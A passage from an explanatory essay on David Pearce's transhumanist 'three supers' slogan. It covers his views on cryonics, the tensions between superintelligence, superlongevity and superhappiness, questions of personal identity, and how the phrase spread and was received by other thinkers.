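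For people who won't live to see a cure, Pearce supports cryonics. He wrote in 2017 that current methods probably destroy too much information in the brain for anyone to revive the patient. He therefore prefers what he calls cryothanasia, in which people enter cold storage while their brains are still in good condition. He plans to do so himself before his "dotage". In the Future of Life Institute conversation *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), he said the aim was to "defang death".

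In that conversation he wanted cryonics to be the default and cryothanasia to be available on request. The manifesto reverses this, with "opt-in cryonics and opt-out cryothanasia" for ageing people who realise they won't otherwise survive. This is probably a slip, since opt-out cryothanasia suggests ending people's lives by default, and he has elsewhere supported a law against killing patients without their prior consent. He also doubts whether anyone would want to revive the patients, because a superintelligence might think it more ethical to use their matter for blissful minds than to bring back "Darwinian malware".

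### Whether blissful minds would understand suffering

The first conflict Pearce names in the manifesto is between superintelligence and superhappiness. Minds that lived between +70 and +100 on his hedonic scale might find even the +60s too dull to revisit, and would have little reason to explore anything below zero. He doubts they would understand the experiences that lead about 700,000 people to kill themselves each year. He thinks a deep understanding of suffering would drive anyone insane, and tentatively predicts that superintelligences will choose "invincible super-ignorance".

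This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 chapter, where Pearce wrote that a superintelligence could no more be ignorant of first-person perspectives than of the second law of thermodynamics. He also criticized digital computers there in almost the same phrase, calling them "invincibly ignorant" about consciousness. By that standard, his blissful descendants would not be full-spectrum superintelligences. They would also lack the shared pain that was supposed to make them benevolent.

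Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a consciousness researcher who shares Pearce's focus on superhappiness, raised a related problem in the 2020 conversation. He thought a mind that sought the truth about everything except one subject would probably fail, and that a real superintelligence would keep all its beliefs open to revision. Pearce said he hoped people would eventually forget the whole Darwinian era, but only after they had done everything possible to prevent suffering. He warned that giving up too early would be extremely dangerous. Even forgetting late carries some risk, because suffering might return through an accident or a mutation, and nobody would know what it was.

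The best solution draws on Pearce's remark that he wants to prevent cluster headaches, not know what they feel like. A doctor can treat cluster headaches without ever having had one, and posthumans could likewise keep a factual knowledge of suffering without reliving it. They could also use insentient AI to watch for its physical signs. This would remove much of the danger, but posthumans would still lack the complete understanding that Pearce required in 2012.

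### Whether the same person would survive

The other two conflicts are about personal identity. Superintelligence conflicts with superlongevity because becoming vastly more intelligent would change people "out of all recognition". Pearce, who distrusts IQ as a measure, illustrates the change by comparing a score of 160 with one of 1,000. Someone who wanted to live for ever might be replaced by a different mind and gain nothing from its long life.

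Superhappiness conflicts with superlongevity for the same reason. Pearce refers to the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. He asks in what sense a superhappy individual would be the same person as a "depressive ancestral namesake", especially once all the miserable memories had gone. He answers that "you'll become a different creature".

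In 2012 Pearce was more reassuring, writing that people could keep as much or as little of their existing preferences as they pleased, though he added that the world of the superhappy would feel unimaginably different. In 2026 he calls such promises to preserve people's preferences, values and relationships "just verbiage" and describes them as his pitch to a conservative audience. Anyone who supported the programme because of those promises has reason to feel misled.

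Ross made a similar objection in 2020. He asks how anyone benefits from becoming posthuman if the posthuman "is no longer me". He borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's example of Odysseus, who refuses the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality. Mortal limits have made Odysseus who he is, so an immortal Odysseus would be someone else. Ross argues that "Pearce the sufferer" is in the same position when he decides for "Pearce the non-sufferer". He concludes that if the capacity to suffer is essential to a person, removing it is equivalent to suicide.

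Ross's conclusion is too strong for modest changes. Jo Cameron is no less a person for feeling little pain, and people don't usually think that a patient has died when a lifelong depression lifts. The conclusion is much more persuasive for the mature forms of Pearce's aims, which would change a person's intellect, moods and memories beyond recognition.

Ross also reports that Bostrom thinks even radical enhancement could preserve what matters to a person under some conditions. The change should be gradual, the person should freely and competently choose each step, old capacities should be able to exist alongside new ones, and the result should fit the person's life story. A slow rise in someone's set-point could meet all of these conditions. Erasing every painful memory probably couldn't, since people can't easily fit a change into a life story they no longer remember. Pearce's concession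 therefore seems right about the distant future he describes, but unnecessary for the first steps towards it.

Pearce doesn't think the conflicts matter, and his view of identity helps to explain why. Qualia Computing's *Ontological Qualia* (2015) lists him, with David Hume and Derek Parfit, as a believer in empty individualism, the view that a person exists only for a moment. In the 2020 conversation, he said that you are a different person from the "namesake" who went to bed last night. If he is right, everyone is always becoming a different person, and becoming superintelligent would be an extreme case of this.

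Pearce's ethics doesn't depend on personal identity lasting over time either. To a negative utilitarian, it makes no difference whether the person who suffers today is the person who feels better tomorrow. Gómez Emilsson argues that empty individualism, the view that each person lasts only a moment, even supports negative utilitarianism. If it is true, a moment of agony is somebody's entire existence, and no later happiness can compensate that person for it.

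The value of superlongevity is much harder to explain on this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that special concern for a future person seems justified only if that person will be me. If nobody persists from one day to the next, nobody can enjoy a thousand-year life. Pearce's answer about the button also implies that a painless death is not bad in itself.

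There would still be good indirect reasons to cure ageing, because it causes illness, frailty and grief, and because many people fear dying. Gómez Emilsson adds that politicians might plan further ahead if they expected to live to see the results. But most of these reasons would weaken as people came closer to superhappiness. Once illness and grief no longer took anyone below hedonic zero, a world of ageless people would be no better by Pearce's strict standard than one in which people died painlessly and equally happy newcomers replaced them.

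Most people do think they will be the same person tomorrow, so superlongevity is worth much more to them, but they may have to limit how far they pursue the other two aims. The limit depends on what makes someone the same person. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, whose chapter follows Pearce's in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, thinks it is a person's characteristic way of acquiring and using experiences. On that account, someone might survive a move from a brain to a computer but not a jump to an IQ of 1,000.

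The conflict is less severe for people born with high intelligence and a high hedonic set-point, because they would not have to become someone else to get them. It mainly affects people who are already adults when the technology arrives and any posthumans who keep upgrading themselves.

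## How the phrase spread and what others made of it

So far as dated sources show, the trio first appeared in a short film, not in Pearce's own writing. The British Institute of Posthuman Studies (BIOPS) made the film, *PostHuman: An Introduction to Transhumanism*, which the technology blog 33rd Square (2013) wrote about on 7 November 2013. The film covers "super longevity, super intelligence and super wellbeing" and briefly presents the ideas of Aubrey de Grey, Ray Kurzweil and Pearce, presumably one thinker for each. Its writers, Marco Vega and Peter Brietbart, had met at Sussex University five years earlier and planned it as the first of a series.

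The film also reached people outside the movement. The technology company SmartThings shared it on its blog, while assuring customers that it did not want to put chips in people's brains.

In September 2014 *H+ Magazine* and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies promoted the film in a post about "the 3 Supers", which quoted Pearce on a "triple S" civilisation. Under the heading of super well-being, the post quoted his prediction that the world's last unpleasant experience will be a datable event, perhaps a tiny pain in some sea creature a few centuries from now. That prediction is about the abolitionist project, not superhappiness. The post also carelessly credits the same statement of BIOPS's purpose to BIOPS in one place and to Pearce in another.

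Pearce was using "triple S" by March 2014, when he told Playground Magazine (2014) that technology could deliver a triple S civilisation if people used it wisely. That was four months after the notice of the film BIOPS, but the dates don't settle who thought of the idea, because the film discusses his work and he may have used the phrase earlier in talks or conversation.

### Before the film

Pearce had combined the three ideas before 2013. In the 2009 interview *The Genomic Bodhisattva*, he mentioned super-intelligent descendants, bliss and "quasi-immortal lives" in one sentence, but didn't name the combination.

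In January 2011, Vallinder (2011) interviewed Pearce for a Swedish transhumanist magazine and asked how abolishing suffering fitted in with the rest of transhumanism. Pearce gave a longer list of goals, including virtual reality and unlimited abundance from nanotechnology, without using the name "three supers". He repeated his argument that none of these goals would make people much happier without a higher hedonic set-point. He called genetically programmed well-being the "backdrop" to other transhumanist visions, and used the same image a year later in City Magazine's *Transhumanism and the Abolitionist Project* (2012).

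The later slogan is easier to remember but obscures this argument, because a list of three aims suggests that someone could reasonably choose only two.

At least one writer chose superabundance instead of superhappiness as the third aim. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* quotes a post from the blog *Accelerating Future* that calls those three "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Self-replicating machines would provide the abundance, and the writer expected any one of the three to radically improve everyone's quality of life. Pearce would reply that the hedonic treadmill would soon cancel most of the gain. The post is undated, so we can't tell from it which trio is older.

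### The order of the aims and the name of the third

Pearce has kept using the slogan in interviews, sometimes with additions. In 2022 he told Brightly Magazine that he wanted a triple S civilisation "for all sentient beings". The phrase also appears in the title of a 2023 episode of the HYPERSCALE podcast, *Ending Human Suffering Using the Three Supers of Transhumanism With David Pearce*.

| Date | Source | Order of the aims |
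|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 33rd Square, on the BIOPS film | Longevity, intelligence, wellbeing |
| March 2014 | Playground Magazine | Intelligence, longevity, happiness |
| September 2014 | Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summary | Intelligence, longevity, well-being |
| September 2014 | Pearce, in the same post | Longevity, intelligence, happiness |
| February 2017 | Pearce, interview with Maitreya One | Longevity, intelligence, happiness |
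| April 2022 | Brightly Magazine | Intelligence, longevity, happiness |
| July 2023 | HYPERSCALE | Longevity, intelligence, happiness |
| July 2026 | Pearce, manifesto | Intelligence, longevity, happiness |

The order of the first two aims varies, but happiness or well-being always comes last. Since happiness matters most to Pearce, the order isn't a ranking.

The order of the three goals can affect what an audience hears about. Pearce's slides for *24 Predictions for the Year 3000* put superhuman bliss first, eternal youth second and full-spectrum superintelligence third. Reynell reports in *Transhumanist David Pearce at UCL* that when Pearce gave the talk at University College London, questions about bliss took up almost an hour. Pearce had to skip many of the other 23 predictions.

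The name of the third aim varies too. The film and the 2014 summary both call it "super well-being", as does Vikoulov in *Three Pillars of Transhumanism*, who calls the three aims "Super Pillars". Well-being can mean much more than feeling good, and a reader might reasonably take "super well-being" to mean good health, close friendships and a worthwhile job. "Superhappiness" makes it much clearer that Pearce wants to change how people feel, though happiness has also had broader meanings. Ross points out that for Aristotle it was an activity, the exercise of what makes a human life flourish, whereas Pearce means a subjective state.

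"Well-being" is also vague about degree. In BLTC's *Superhappiness*, Pearce notes that the Transhumanist Declaration calls for the well-being of all sentience, but that well-being runs from "the barest contentment" to experiences far better than anyone can now imagine. The prefix "super" restores some sense of degree, and Pearce defends it by comparing happiness with height. Few people want to be a thousand metres tall, and nobody would gain if everyone grew taller, because the advantage of height lies in being taller than others. He thinks happiness is more like intelligence and lifespan, which transhumanists want to increase without limit, and that stopping at the minimum needed to end suffering would be arbitrary.

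This is the best reason for grouping the three aims together. It assumes that happiness can keep increasing, and Pearce admits that researchers dispute whether pain and pleasure even lie on a single scale. He also calls the word "happiness" "lame" shorthand for emotional well-being in the richest sense. Neither term refers to the end of suffering, his first priority.

### Ross's three limits

Ross credits Pearce with promoting the three categories and makes them the framework for much of his book. He calls them a "typology of positions" and matches each to a human limit: superlongevity to mortality, superintelligence to ignorance, and super well-being to suffering. One chapter is about living "forever", and the next covers "unlimited" intelligence and well-being. A later chapter compares the transhumanist response to suffering with the Buddhist one.

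Ross's larger claim is that transhumanists think anything about human beings can be treated as a technical problem. He draws on existentialist and Buddhist philosophers to argue that limits are essential to the meaning of being human. Matching each aim to a limit makes his disagreement with transhumanists easy to see. It works well for superlongevity, since people who stopped ageing would escape one of the main limits on human life.

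The match is looser for the other two. A superintelligence could know far more than any human and still be ignorant of a great deal, and Pearce himself predicts that blissful minds will choose not to understand suffering. Super well-being is also much more than the removal of suffering. Ross treats the third aim as the defeat of a limit, and so mostly discusses the abolitionist project and says less about why anyone would want happiness far above today's range.

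Ross's main source for Pearce's views on well-being appears to be the 2011 interview, which never mentions the three supers. In it, Pearce warned Vallinder that uniform bliss could cause personal and social stagnation, and said that a blissed-out heroin user "isn't going anywhere". Ross leaves this out of his summary of Pearce's position.

### Thomas on why well-being gets less attention

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) uses the "so-called 'three supers'" to show how transhumanists differ. He thinks some of their main differences lie in how much they emphasise each aim. They also disagree about how to achieve these aims. On longevity, some hope to repair the body, while others want to move the mind into a computer. On intelligence, some expect AI to leave humans far behind, while others think AI will remain a tool and that genetic engineering and drugs are more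 realistic ways to make people cleverer.

Thomas finds no comparable split over well-being, which he describes as "tellingly less prominent" in transhumanist thought. He gives two reasons. First, well-being is fuzzy, whereas age is easy to measure and intelligence at least has IQ tests, though he considers those dubious. He mentions Pearce's gradients of bliss as an attempt to quantify well-being, but says the aim remains much less defined than the others. Second, well-being, like politics, requires people to engage with values, and he thinks transhumanists tend to have an engineering mindset and to prefer problems they can measure and solve.

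Pearce is an exception, but one person can't refute a claim about a whole movement, and Pearce concedes in the 2026 manifesto that other transhumanists put more stress on longevity or intelligence. Other signs also suggest that Thomas is right about prominence. *Transhumanism*, a 2020 reference entry by Multicore and Kaj_Sotala on the AI Alignment Forum, lists the BIOPS film among its sources. Its definition gives AI, cognitive enhancement and life extension as examples of the technologies involved. Well-being isn't mentioned, although the entry links to another on abolitionism.

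The explanation is less convincing than the observation. If IQ tests are as poor as Thomas thinks, intelligence is also hard to measure, yet transhumanists discuss it constantly. Living much longer also raises many questions about values, such as who should get the treatment and how many children people should have.

Pearce had suggested a simpler reason in 2011, when he told Vallinder that changing the brain's reward pathways "doesn't set one's pulse racing" compared with more exotic technologies. He quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that happiness is pretty to feel but dry to talk about. A machine cleverer than any human makes a better story than a higher happiness set-point. Many people may also assume that being brilliant and never growing old would make them happy, so happiness wouldn't seem to need its own research programme.

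Thomas's point about values identifies a weakness in how Pearce has presented superhappiness. Pearce told Playground Magazine in 2014 that people could keep their existing values, which makes superhappiness sound like a neutral technical improvement. But people who value hardship, or who think sadness is sometimes the right response to events, would be accepting a contested view of the good life along with the treatment.

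### Bostrom, Humanity+ and David Wood

Bostrom had a similar list years before the film. According to Ross, Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, in health, cognition or emotion, far beyond what any human could reach without technology. The definition comes from his essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008), which he first circulated in 2006. More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

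Bostrom's three capacities, health, cognition and emotion, largely correspond to the three supers. But he requires only one to be greatly enhanced, so a brilliant but miserable being could count as posthuman, whereas a triple S civilisation needs all three supers. Bostrom also doesn't rank the capacities.

Similar groupings are common, and anyone who sorted human enhancements into a few broad categories could arrive at one independently. EA Forum's *Transhumanism*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, refers to technologies that could extend life, improve wellbeing and increase intelligence, without using the word "super" or mentioning Pearce. Pearce's list therefore may not have come from Bostrom's, even though the two founded an organisation together.

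Qualia Computing's *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* applies Pearce's label to another of Bostrom's works, in which a posthuman writes to a present-day human about how good its life is. The label fits the letter reasonably well, but its use here is evidence of the blog's view of Bostrom, not of where Bostrom got his ideas.

Humanity+ covers all three aims in its introductory material, but in older and broader language. Max More's essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, on the organisation's website, describes posthumans who are free from ageing and inevitable death, think far better than humans and have more refined emotions. More leaves the emotional changes to individual choice, suggesting "more joy, less anger, or whatever changes each individual prefers". He also includes freedom of bodily form, space colonies and virtual worlds. Elsewhere he has written that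 transhumanism is about "continual improvement, not perfection or paradise". Pearce's slogan would therefore be an awkward summary of More's philosophy, since Pearce calls his own programme paradise-engineering.

David Wood chairs the discussion group London Futurists and chaired Pearce's talk at University College London. He told Wilson, in *We need to talk about transhumanism*, a *Spectator* article apparently from 2021, that all transhumanists agree on superlongevity, superintelligence and superhappiness. He added a fourth aim, fairness, by which he meant "transhumanism for all, rather than transhumanism for the one per cent". Pearce's phrase "for all sentient beings" implies something similar, but the short version of the slogan leaves out who would benefit.

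Wood's own writing suggests that the agreement is weaker than he told Wilson. The preface to his book *Vital Foresight*, included in *Follow-ups from the future of Transhumanist Studies* (2021) on his blog dw2, introduces transhumanism with older definitions by Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Vita-More's includes longer life, greater intelligence, control over one's personality and the ability to leave the planet, but not happiness. Wood's stated goal in the preface is "sustainable superabundance", and a Digital Podcast episode about his work on it covers seven types.

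David Wood sometimes includes well-being among his goals and sometimes doesn't. The Live Forever Club's notice of another of his books, *Transcending Politics*, promises "unprecedented health, intelligence, wellbeing, democracy, and liberty", which is close to the trio with two political aims added. But another summary of his programme, on dw2, has three different pillars: harnessing accelerating technology, improving politics and defeating ageing. Superintelligence falls under the first and superlongevity is the third, but superhappiness has no clear place.
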